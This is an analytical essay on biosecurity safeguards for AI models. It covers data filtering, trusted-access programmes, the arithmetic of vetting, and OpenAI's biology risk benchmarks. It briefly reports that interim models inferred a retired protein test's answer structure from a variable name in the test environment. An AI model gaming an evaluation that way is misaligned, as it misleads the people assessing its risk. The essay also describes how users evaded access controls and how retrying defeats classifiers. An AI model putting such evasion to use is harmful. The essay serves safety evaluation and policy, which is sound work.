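Biological design tools add to the problem because many of them are open too. A novice might not know how to use one, but a language model could help. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model agents and found that they could manage the first steps of choosing and running such tools. The RAND researchers think this could reduce the expertise an attacker needs, though they say someone still has to test whether the agents can design anything dangerous. Removing virology from a language model would not necessarily remove its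 ability to operate these tools, which depends mostly on general skill with software.

The third premise is more plausible for the newest capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six to 12 months. A leading developer might keep a new capability from attackers for roughly that long by leaving it out of its public model. The delay could help if governments and laboratories used it to prepare, but it would end unless the developers of open-weight models left out the same material.

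Filtering is more important for developers of open-weight models, because they can't enforce other safeguards once people have downloaded the weights, but it is not enough by itself. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, warns companies against treating filtering as a robust solution for these models. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable, partly because a good model can reason about information its user provides. This applies to closed models too, especially as they do more of their own searching. But if people can find the information with a search engine, the model gives them less of an advantage.

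### Controlling the data itself

If one company filters out the dangerous data, every other company can still use it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposed instead controlling the data before anyone trains on it. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of controlling biological data to prevent its misuse with AI.

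The proposal would leave most biological data open. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says it would restrict only the narrow band of data that would materially increase the potential for misuse, under rules similar to those for sensitive health records. The main concern is new data that connects a pathogen's genes to how it behaves. A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five tiers, with stricter controls for more dangerous data.

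Researchers already have to apply for access to some collections of medical records, including the US programme All of Us and the British service OpenSAFELY. Those systems protect patients' privacy, but they show that scientists can do useful work with data that isn't public.

The proposal would help with the third premise because it would affect open-weight developers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also be more precise than a text filter, since someone would classify the data when it was produced instead of searching for it later among hundreds of millions of documents. But it can do little about data already published and copied, so it would mainly prevent future models from gaining abilities that current ones lack.

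Pandemics are the hardest case. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a writer who admires the proposal, considers how the tiers would have worked when the disease first appeared. In the first weeks of an outbreak, scientists who have never worked together need data on the new pathogen immediately. If that data fell into a restricted tier, they would need an exemption or very fast approval. Even a few days' delay could do serious harm, and an exemption would release the data just when interest in it was highest.

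Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that she was more concerned about open-source biological tools and data, including those from universities, than about what drug companies produce, because the companies already restrict access to much of theirs. She also said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which suggests that controls on new data could still make a difference.

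### Protection that an attacker can overcome

Later training can sometimes restore knowledge that a developer left out of a model. This is a serious weakness if the weights are public or stolen. It matters less for a closed model, because the developer controls who can change the weights.

A safeguard can still be useful if a determined attacker can defeat it. O'Brien and colleagues think that restoring the missing knowledge to one of their models could take considerable expert help and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. A state could easily afford that, but the people who would gain most from a model's biological knowledge are novices, who are often the least able to restore it.

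Extra work also gives other people more chances to notice an attack. Someone who has to spend months finding money and expert help may give up, make a mistake or approach a person who reports them. In a layered strategy like the one RAND recommends, filtering would be worth having even if it only slowed some attackers.

But filtering makes an attack harder only to the extent that the knowledge is hard to get elsewhere. If an open-weight model that anyone can download for free offers the same help, a gap in ChatGPT's knowledge would delay the attacker by perhaps an afternoon. If the only other source is a specialist who must be persuaded to help, the same gap might stop the attack. Before training a second model for this reason, a developer should test whether the knowledge it plans to remove is still hard to get from open-weight models.

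## The argument that a separate model is easier to keep in trusted hands

A developer that can't keep dangerous knowledge out of its models can still try to control who uses them. A separate biology model looks easier to control than a general one. The developer can give it to a few thousand known scientists, keep it off the public service and shut it down without affecting other users. An OpenAI spokesperson gave a related reason for restricting GPT-Rosalind in April, saying that trusted access lets the company offer more capable systems to verified users sooner while managing the risk. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?* reports the statement, relaying a Time magazine article.

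A developer can vet the users of either kind of model, so a separate model adds protection only if it leaves attackers less to reach through the public service or limits the damage when a safeguard fails.

### How OpenAI vets organisations

OpenAI approves organisations rather than individual scientists. It checks whether an applicant has a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control access. Private applicants also go through business verification and compliance screening, which should catch fake companies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an authorised employee can apply, but a verified owner or administrator has to accept the terms and activate access.

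The approved organisation then does part of the vetting. It chooses the users, gives each only the access they need, guards against misuse by insiders and removes people who no longer need the model. Infobae reported that organisations using GPT-Rosalind-6 must also have a qualified person review the output before anyone uses it for an experiment, a publication or another important decision. Sharing the vetting lets OpenAI serve a large company without investigating every employee, but a dishonest employee can get access because OpenAI trusts the company.

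Approved organisations don't all get the same access. OpenAI has two tiers:

- Research is for frontier biological work and includes GPT-Rosalind-6 and a version of GPT-Rosalind-5.5.
- Discovery is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and interpreting protocols. It uses GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring.

An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to move up to Research. These tiers weaken the case for a separate model, because OpenAI already had one that only approved customers could use and still chose to vary its safeguards. Separate weights divide users into two groups, the public and approved customers, but OpenAI wanted at least three levels of trust.

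Government bodies have a separate access route, limited to approved work in biosecurity, biosafety, public health and biodefence. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for government and allied partners working on early warning systems, outbreak planning, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. According to the vendor blog Bind, one partner is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which is trying to develop vaccines against epidemic threats faster.

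A health ministry's identity is easy to confirm, but its work may be harder to judge because the approved uses include OpenAI's category of "biological threat assessment", which can require some of the same knowledge as a weapons programme. Trust in a government user therefore depends heavily on which government it is.

University laboratories in the United States can apply through an academic plan if their university has no enterprise agreement with OpenAI. The head of the laboratory applies, and approval doesn't extend to the rest of the university. The plan gives access to the model through OpenAI's own products but not through its API.

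Once a customer has access, OpenAI monitors for misuse, security problems the customer hasn't fixed, and changes in who is using the model or why. It can respond by asking for an explanation, adding monitoring, requiring fixes, or narrowing or revoking access.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without real-time blocking, so a malicious customer might have received several dangerous answers before a reviewer noticed. It is not clear whether GPT-Rosalind-6 works the same way. Infobae's report on the launch does not mention real-time blocking. The safety addendum for version 6 uses the heading "Model behavior and system safeguards" where the June document referred only to model-level boundaries. This may mean that OpenAI has added safeguards outside the model, but a heading is weak evidence.

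### Anthropic's version

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported in August that Anthropic planned to use trusted access to help professional researchers whom Fable 5 still couldn't serve. The Life Sciences Verification Program followed in September. According to Arab 48's *أنثروبيك" تنقل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى "التجارب البيولوجيّة* (2026), specialists in the programme use Anthropic's models with safeguards modified for drug discovery, biological research, clinical development and manufacturing.

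IntuitionLabs (2026), a technology vendor, described the programme in September as invite-only. Life scientists can now apply, according to Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic may have widened access since then. When Anthropic exempted some users from its output classifiers in 2025, its criteria were similar to OpenAI's. It manually checked whether an organisation was legitimate, complied with its policies and had good information security.

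| | OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get access | Approved organisations worldwide, with separate routes for governments and US university laboratories | Vetted life-sciences professionals |
| What is relaxed | Refusals in biology; version 5.5 also launched without real-time blocking | Biology safeguards, to suit professional research; the others stay in place |
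| What is recorded | Classifier alerts, account and organisation activity, and the results of any specialist review | All traffic on the most capable models for 30 days, under the June policy; some customers can now avoid retention by Anthropic |
| How access ends | OpenAI narrows or revokes it after a review | Neither Arab 48 nor IntuitionLabs describes a procedure |

Anthropic's programme for security researchers gives some idea of how the company can adjust one model for different customers. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes three tiers with different safeguards on the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so a customer can move up a tier without changing models.

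OpenAI also gives vetted biologists looser safeguards on its general products. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a "less restricted version of our services" for selected institutions, which OpenAI assesses partly on their biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledged there that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some researchers. OpenAI said in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, a general model, that it could release the model widely and still keep the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users.

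### How much misuse vetting could prevent

Separate weights would matter if, for example, one in every 100,000 users were malicious. A public model with 100 million users would then have 1,000 malicious ones, and if its classifier missed 1% of them, 10 would get the help they wanted.

Suppose the developer also gives 10,000 approved scientists a model that answers their dual-use questions. If scientists are malicious at the same rate as the public, we would expect 0.1 malicious users in that group, or one across ten such groups.

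| Design | Malicious users who get help from the public model | Malicious users among approved scientists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general model, with looser safeguards for scientists | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| A separate biology model, while the public model is also dangerous | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| A separate biology model, while the public model lacks the dangerous capability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

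Training a separate model makes no difference in the second row, because the 10 malicious users don't need it. The total falls by 99% only if the public model lacks the capability, which requires something like data filtering. OpenAI's arrangement in June was closest to the second row, because OpenAI also rated the widely available GPT-5.5 High for biology. GPT-Rosalind-6 belongs in the first row, because it shares its weights with the general model.

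The result also depends on how many of the approved scientists are malicious. If one in 1,000 were, the group would contain 10 malicious users, the same number that get help from the public model. Those 10 would still have access to a separate biology model even if the public model were completely harmless.

The people who most want a dangerous capability have the strongest reason to apply for it, so a rate of one in 1,000 is less implausible than it sounds. Suppose all 1,000 malicious users applied and the developer turned away 99% of them. The 10 who got in would make up one in 1,000 of the approved group. That would require vetting to be as good at stopping malicious people as the classifier. Most malicious users probably wouldn't apply, because they would need an institution behind them and would leave a record of who they were.

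The classifier's 1% miss rate is also a guess, and probably too low. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the best models on its refusal benchmark, BioTIER, refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts. If the classifier missed 10% of malicious users, the public model would help 100 of them instead of 10, and approved scientists would be an equal source of misuse only if one in 100 were malicious.

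But a classifier's miss rate for prompts is different from its miss rate for people. Suppose it misses 10% of dangerous prompts and each attempt is independent. Someone who needs one answer and tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting it, while someone who needs ten different answers and tries once for each has almost no chance of getting them all. So a classifier protects much better against a long project than against a single dangerous question, especially if the developer bans people after several blocked requests.

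Counting malicious users also treats them as equally dangerous. An approved scientist usually has a laboratory, materials and colleagues, while most members of the public have none of these. If a malicious scientist were 100 times as likely to cause serious harm as a malicious member of the public, the 0.1 malicious users among 10,000 scientists would pose as much risk as the 10 who get help from the public model.

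A small group is at least easier to monitor. If 10,000 scientists triggered 50 alerts a day, a few specialists could read them all. The same rate among 100 million users would produce 500,000 alerts a day. This is an advantage of trusted access, but Anthropic has it without separate weights, because it can monitor Mythos accounts separately from Fable accounts.

### The scientists Anthropic blocked

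In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude might have contributed to biological weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* says that they hid their locations and aims. One researcher was in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and reached it through US-based virtual infrastructure with an automatically generated account. Anthropic also found requests made through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

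These cases don't directly test a trusted-access programme, since Tom's Guide doesn't describe any of the scientists as vetted users. OpenAI's business verification would probably have stopped the automatically generated account. The platform would be harder to screen, because it might pass as a genuine scientific company and vetting it would reveal little about the researchers using it.

OpenAI tries to close this gap by limiting GPT-Rosalind to an organisation's own authorised staff. Customers may not share logins or offer the model to outsiders through a product or service. A dishonest customer could break these rules, but OpenAI would then have clear grounds to end that customer's access without proving that anyone was making a weapon.

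Intent is very hard to prove. Tom's Guide points out that a single biology request can look perfectly legitimate, so Anthropic acted on a pattern of behaviour. Concealment makes a pattern more suspicious, but a scientist in an unsupported region would have to hide their location to use Claude even for harmless work. Military ties are ambiguous too, because armed forces also develop vaccines and other defences.

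Anthropic could reasonably block these users without being sure what they intended, because someone might be harmed while it waited for proof. The cases are therefore better evidence that professional scientists will evade access rules than that these users were building weapons. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters article in Business Standard, says the report "met some skepticism" but doesn't say who the sceptics were or what they doubted. One good reason for caution is that Anthropic holds the account records, so outsiders can't easily check its interpretation of them.

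The cases give some support to having a separate, restricted model, provided the public model lacks the dangerous capability. These scientists would then have gained little by hiding, and would have had to apply for the restricted model under their own names or an invented identity. But if the public model were as capable as Claude, they could have kept using it and ignored the restricted one.

### The shutdown of June 2026

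Even good vetting will sometimes fail, so a developer also wants to limit the consequences when it does. A separate biology model might help, because scientists and the public would use different models, and a problem with one need not affect users of the other. Anthropic's experience in June is the best available test of this idea, although it began with concerns about cybersecurity rather than biology.

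On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both for everyone. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* reported that Anthropic was complying with a US Department of Commerce export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

Security experts disputed that the models were unusually dangerous. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research by Amazon on Fable and said he found no risks that other publicly available models didn't also pose (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). If he was right, a developer can lose a product because of a weakness that its competitors' products share.

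The shutdown shows a disadvantage of using the same weights for every product. The government was worried about hacking, but its directive applied to the whole model, so every user lost access, whatever they were using it for. Biologists lost little this time because Fable 5 was blocking almost all biology requests and Anthropic had not yet opened Mythos 5 to biologists. If the September programme had already existed, approved laboratories would have lost their main model for 19 days.

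A separate biology model might have stayed online, depending on how Anthropic had made it. OpenAI found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was roughly as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, or somewhat worse, because further training in biology leaves most of a model's other skills in place. A biology model trained from Mythos 5 would probably have kept much of its hacking ability, so officials worried about that ability would have had good reason to restrict the biology model too. One trained from an older, weaker model would have been less likely to be restricted under this directive, but probably also worse at biology.

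Anthropic also withdrew Mythos 5, which was restricted to vetted security defenders and infrastructure providers. This may be because a developer can know that an organisation is trustworthy without knowing the citizenship of everyone who works there.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released its new general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI called this temporary and said that government approval of customers shouldn't become the long-term default. The blogger thezvi objected in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that officials were making political decisions about individual customers without clear rules. About two weeks later, OpenAI released the model to the public, and a White House official said that companies did not need permission.

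Some people want governments to have more say. In the Time article that Vesti.bg relays, US congressman Mark DeSaulnier said that the federal government has a role in deciding who can use dangerous models. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation, compared leaving the choice to developers with letting companies decide how much pollution to put in drinking water. A government might be more accountable than a company, but the events of June suggest that it can change its definition of a trusted user within days. Laboratories that depend on a restricted model would need a backup under either design.

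Separate weights can limit the damage when someone gets past the public product's classifiers, but not when the developer approves the wrong customer. That customer gets the restricted capability under either design, until the developer notices and revokes access.

### Who is left out

Trusted access now lets approved scientists avoid some chatbot refusals, but honest scientists who can't qualify still have to put up with them. James Diggans, who leads biosecurity policy at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told Time that it was frustrating when chatbots refused virologists' questions but that he thought it was the right decision.

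OpenAI's conditions suit large organisations best. A drug company already has compliance staff, managed accounts and a procedure for removing former employees' access. A four-person laboratory may work just as responsibly without any of these, and setting them up would take time from research. OpenAI's application routes are also for organisations and university laboratories, so an independent scientist without an institution has no obvious way to get access.

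Developers can vet individuals. Anthropic, for example, lets independent researchers apply for one tier of its cybersecurity programme, which adjusts the safeguards on Mythos and other models. Biology may justify more caution, because security researchers can often show a public record of finding and reporting flaws, while a biologist's risky experiments may leave no public trace. But a developer could still consider a biologist's publications, references and laboratory approvals.

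Scientists outside the United States have fewer ways to get access. Eligible organisations around the world can now apply for GPT-Rosalind, but OpenAI's academic plan, which includes free seats, covers only laboratories at US universities. A university laboratory in Kenya or Brazil would have to apply under a commercial agreement. It might also need the model more, if it were studying an outbreak that had not reached richer countries. In June, Anthropic's users learned that a model could become unavailable overnight because of a rule about nationality.

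Price is probably a smaller obstacle than eligibility. *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gave October prices for the Research and Discovery models of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates, an analysis that used 200,000 input tokens and produced 20,000 output tokens would cost $1.50. GPT-Rosalind-6 came later and has different rates.

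Free subscriptions don't solve the eligibility problem either. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced a year of free or discounted Claude for 10,000 researchers worldwide. But Anthropic makes Mythos available only through its trusted access programmes, so a virologist with one of these subscriptions would still need separate approval to use it.

If the developer in the earlier example admitted another 10,000 scientists from small or foreign laboratories, and they were as honest as the first group, it would expect to add 0.1 malicious users. That is a small risk to take to help thousands of people do useful research. But if weaker checks meant that one in 1,000 of the newcomers was malicious, the developer would add 10 malicious users, as many as get help from the public model.

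A developer can't know in advance which of these figures is closer to the truth. It could admit scientists with little documentation to something like OpenAI's Discovery tier, monitor their use and give them more access as they build up a record. OpenAI restricts that tier to work inside approved organisations, but it could admit smaller laboratories or individuals without changing the model.

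## How benchmarks are used to judge biological risk

The burden that strict vetting puts on honest scientists is justified only if the model could really help someone make a weapon. Developers can't safely test that from start to finish, so they give the model questions about work that a weapon maker would find difficult and compare its scores with those of human experts. OpenAI published such results for GPT-5.5 and for the biology model trained from it. Comparing the two gives the best public evidence on whether specialised training makes a model more dangerous.

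### From a test score to a level

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company gets from a test to a decision. The process has roughly five steps:

1. OpenAI chooses a capability whose absence would hold an attacker back. For High, which concerns novices and known threats, it assumes that one of the main obstacles is learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. For Critical, it looks at obstacles such as thinking of new threats and designing new pathogens.
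2. It collects questions that require the capability, preferably ones whose answers have never been published.
3. It sets an indicative threshold, which for High comes from how well experts did on the same questions.
4. It runs the model with various prompts and tools to get the best performance it can, and allows for questions the model refuses.
5. It considers the scores alongside other evidence, such as red-teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model), and assigns a level. The level determines how strong the safeguards have to be.

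The thresholds are indicative, and no fixed number of passes makes a model High. GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds for High, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, though it said laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion. OpenAI had already taken the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 because the model could potentially help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025).

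The level also leaves OpenAI fairly free to choose its safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 all High, but it sells two of them to the public and the other two only to approved organisations.

### Four tests for High

ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions, which OpenAI adapted from a multiple-choice set by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question describes a published laboratory procedure containing a serious error and the bad result it produced, and the model has to explain in its own words how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. It set the threshold at 54%, a score better than about 80% of the group achieved.

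TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that aren't available online. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had personally used, changing several steps if a protocol came from a publication. They wrote three questions about each protocol, 156 in total, by introducing subtle mistakes and describing what went wrong. Twelve other experts took the test, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

OpenAI built the knowledge set with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, covering five stages of creating a biological threat. Some answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure, and finding others would require tracking down a paper's author. The 80% threshold is a group score. OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question and marked those answers as if one person had given them, which usually produces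 a higher score than a typical member would get. It scores the model similarly, using the model's most common answer to each question over 32 attempts.

SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions about laboratory problems, some with images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the true statements and none of the false ones. A random guess is unlikely to be right, because four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, close to the virologists' 80th percentile.

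Because the thresholds depend on how well people did, a model can pass a test that experts find hard and fail one they find easier. For example, OpenAI's models exceed the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols with subtle errors, but fall short on ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols with glaring errors.

### Sequence and protein tests for Critical

In June 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on two types of design task that it considered relevant to its Critical threshold. In one, the model saw five similar proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target, and had to pick the one that had worked in the laboratory. AlphaFold had rated all five highly, so the model could not succeed by relying on AlphaFold's scores. In the other, the model designed DNA sequences to attach to proteins that control genes. OpenAI measured how often the model's designs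 beat those of Ledidi, a free and fairly simple program, over 550 tasks.

The models did very badly on both tasks. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 found the right protein 3.13% of the time, even when OpenAI counted success on any of four attempts, and beat Ledidi 13.64% of the time. In June, OpenAI gave the thresholds as 50% for the protein task and 80% for the DNA task, but in September it said it had used 30% and 90%. The difference didn't affect any rating, because no model came close to either set of thresholds. But a model that scored 40% on the protein task would be above the September threshold and below the June one.

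OpenAI has since retired both tests. In the protein test, only one protein in each group worked. OpenAI had not told the models this, but some interim versions inferred it from the name of a variable in the test environment. A model could then score 20% by picking one protein at random from each group, against a threshold of 30%. In the DNA test, another computer model scored the designs, so a high score might mean only that the model being tested had learned to reproduce the scoring model's errors.

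The current set has four tests, three of them new, and relies on laboratory measurements. OpenAI tested both the ordinary version of Astra and a helpful-only version that it had trained not to refuse. The table gives the better of the two results.

| What the model has to predict | How OpenAI scores it | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered versions of a gene-therapy virus assemble | Match between predicted and real rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
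| How single changes affect the function of a human protein | Share of the variation in results that the predictions explain | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How readily certain animal viruses enter cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | Size of the prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. It came closest on the gene-therapy task, where it scored 0.528. That was well above the 0.288 scored by a simple baseline using an open-weight protein model, but no better than the 0.529 scored by OpenAI's previous general model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

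These thresholds are less firm than the ones for High. OpenAI can't set them by asking a novice-level question and seeing how experts do, because Critical concerns things that experts can't yet do easily. For the three new tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and in one case also on a statistical baseline. It acknowledged that the thresholds were difficult to set and expects to revise them.

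Low scores on these tests are more informative than high scores would be. In the human-protein task, for instance, OpenAI gives the model measurements for about half the mutations and asks it to predict the rest. This is much easier than designing something new, so a model that can't do it probably can't design a new threat either, but a model that did it well might still be unable to design one.

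### What the models scored

The table below shows scores on the High tests and the two retired design tests. The scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 are raw, so refusals scored zero. For the two newer models, brackets show OpenAI's adjusted score, which counts refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
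| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 37.3% | 36.4% | 41.4% (45.4%) | – |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 44.1% | 53.3% | 48.4% (63.5%) | – |
| Gryphon Scientific knowledge set | 80% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 63.3% (90.0%) | 78.3% (85.0%) |
| SecureBio virology troubleshooting | 31% | 53.7% | 51.2% | 55.8% (63.1%) | – |
| Finding the protein that binds | 50% in June, 30% in September | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.0% | Retired |
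| Designing DNA sequences | 80% in June, 90% in September | 13.8% | 13.6% | 11.3% | Retired |

Infobae gave GPT-Rosalind-6's score on only one of the tests in the table, but it also reported that the model exceeded three of the four High thresholds after adjustment. The model probably missed the threshold for ProtocolQA, since Astra did too. OpenAI's addendum lists all four of the newer Critical tests for GPT-Rosalind-6, and the company kept the model below Critical.

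The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matters most for choosing between the two designs. Biology training made little difference on three of the four High tests. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was about one question worse on ProtocolQA, fewer than two questions better on the Gryphon set and about eight questions worse on virology. But it scored 9.2 percentage points higher on TroubleshootingBench, or about 14 more questions right out of 156.

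That gain is larger than any OpenAI reported on its four benchmarks of useful biology, where the largest gain was 7.4 points, also in laboratory work. Teaching a model to be a better laboratory assistant seems to have improved the skill that OpenAI thinks novices lack, even without training aimed at threats. Some of the gain may instead come from GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refusing fewer questions, because OpenAI didn't adjust the June scores for refusals.

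The extra biology training didn't change the model's level. OpenAI rated both models High, although on raw scores GPT-5.5 exceeded two of the High thresholds and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 exceeded three. A developer who gives a model a moderate amount of extra biology training may therefore make it noticeably better at one of the tasks used to set its level without changing the level itself. The biology model would then formally need no stronger safeguards, even though it was a little more dangerous.

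### When the model refuses to take the test

A model that refuses a dangerous question may or may not be able to answer it correctly, so refusals make its knowledge hard to measure. This problem gets worse as developers train their models to refuse more often.

Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and refuses the other 10. There are three reasonable ways to score it:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
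|---|---|---|
| Raw: a refusal counts as wrong | 75 out of 100 | 75% |
| Refusals left out | 75 out of 90 | 83.3% |
| Adjusted: a refusal counts as correct | 85 out of 100 | 85% |

The raw score is closest to what a user would get from that version of the model. Leaving refusals out gives a fair estimate of the model's knowledge if the refused questions are about as hard as the others, but they may well be harder, since models tend to refuse the most specialised questions. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on the score. OpenAI uses this limit to judge whether a model is High, while SecureBio leaves refusals out.

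With a threshold of 80%, the model in the example would fail on its raw score but pass by either of the other methods. The real models' results on the Gryphon set were very similar. GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right and refused 9.4% of the questions, while Astra got 63.3% right and refused 29.2%. Both raw scores are below the threshold, but the adjusted scores, 85.0% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 90.0% for Astra, are above it.

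The scores and refusal rates don't add up exactly (78.3 plus 9.4 is 87.7, not 85.0), probably because OpenAI scores the most common of 32 answers. A model can refuse a question on a few attempts and still get it right overall.

The set has only 60 questions, so the scores can be converted to approximate question counts. Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers, or 54 with refusals counted as correct, so it refused or gave a deliberately incomplete answer to about 16 questions. GPT-Rosalind-6's scores correspond to 47 and 51, so it did the same for about four. On the remaining questions, Astra got 38 of 44 right (86%) and GPT-Rosalind-6 got 47 of 56 (84%).

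That would be expected if the two models have the same weights, as Infobae reported. The 15-point gap in their raw scores would then come from a difference in refusals, not in knowledge.

Comparing the two models also provides a rare check on the adjustment. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered about 12 questions that Astra refused, and got about nine more right. If it also got three of the four remaining refused questions right, it would score about 50 out of 60, or 83%. The adjusted score for GPT-Rosalind-6 is close to this, but Astra's is about seven points too high. This estimate relies on a small number of questions and assumes that the two models gave much the same answers to the others. Still, 83% is above the threshold, so the adjustment led OpenAI to the correct conclusion about the threshold in both cases.

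An adjusted score can therefore rise because a model has become more cautious. Astra's scores on some tests seemed to jump, and OpenAI attributed most of the increase to safety training rather than greater ability. The adjustment adds 15 points to Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench and four on ProtocolQA.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused only 1.8% of the Gryphon questions, so its score hardly needed adjusting. That score, 81.1%, is close to the 83% estimated for Astra's weights, so September's general model performed about as well on this test as June's biology specialist. However, OpenAI believes that both the Gryphon set and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer get clearly better scores, and is considering retiring them.

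A more direct solution is to test a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI does this for the Critical tests, many of which cover subjects that its ordinary models are trained to avoid. The helpful-only version of Astra did slightly better than the ordinary one on two of the three new tests and slightly worse on the third, so refusals probably didn't lower the ordinary version's scores much on those tests.

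Other test conditions can matter as much as refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 61.6% on SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, which covers highly specialised knowledge. On 30 October it corrected the figure to 59.2%, because Astra could search the web during the test and the models it was compared with could not.

### GPT-6.2 and the limits of the current tests

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. Both are rated High for biology, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The blogger thezvi, who reviewed the system card, wrote that scores on the High tests had fallen slightly since GPT-6 Astra and that scores on the Critical tests had improved slightly overall.

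SecureBio's independent tests of GPT-6.2 Astra also gave mixed results. Excluding refusals, the model scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on a newer version that is harder to pass by spotting clues in the questions, which suggests that such shortcuts don't explain the result. It did modestly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens, but worse in molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. SecureBio concluded that the model was not a distinct step up in biological capability.

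The results were different when evaluators gave the model longer tasks. In one SecureBio test, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool using only the scientific papers about it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the original tools' performance, depending on the task, so it sometimes built a better tool than the scientists had. This is more worrying than a slightly higher quiz score, because it means withholding a biological design tool may not keep it from someone who has the paper and a good general model.

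*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several other new tests. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to measure whether the model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. In another, the model has to invent new methods in computational biology, and its originality is graded separately from its accuracy. In a third, by Sequitur Research, the model runs weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes without help.

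These tests are much closer to the work of a real project than multiple-choice questions are, but their results are harder to turn into a decision. Sequitur found large improvements, according to thezvi, but OpenAI had not yet decided what score on its test would be concerning. Until it does, even a very good result can't move a model to the next level the way a score on the Gryphon set can.

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is useful evidence against a Critical rating, because none of the four prediction tests measures whether a model can think of something new. But a more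 knowledgeable attacker might have got better ideas from the model by using better prompts.

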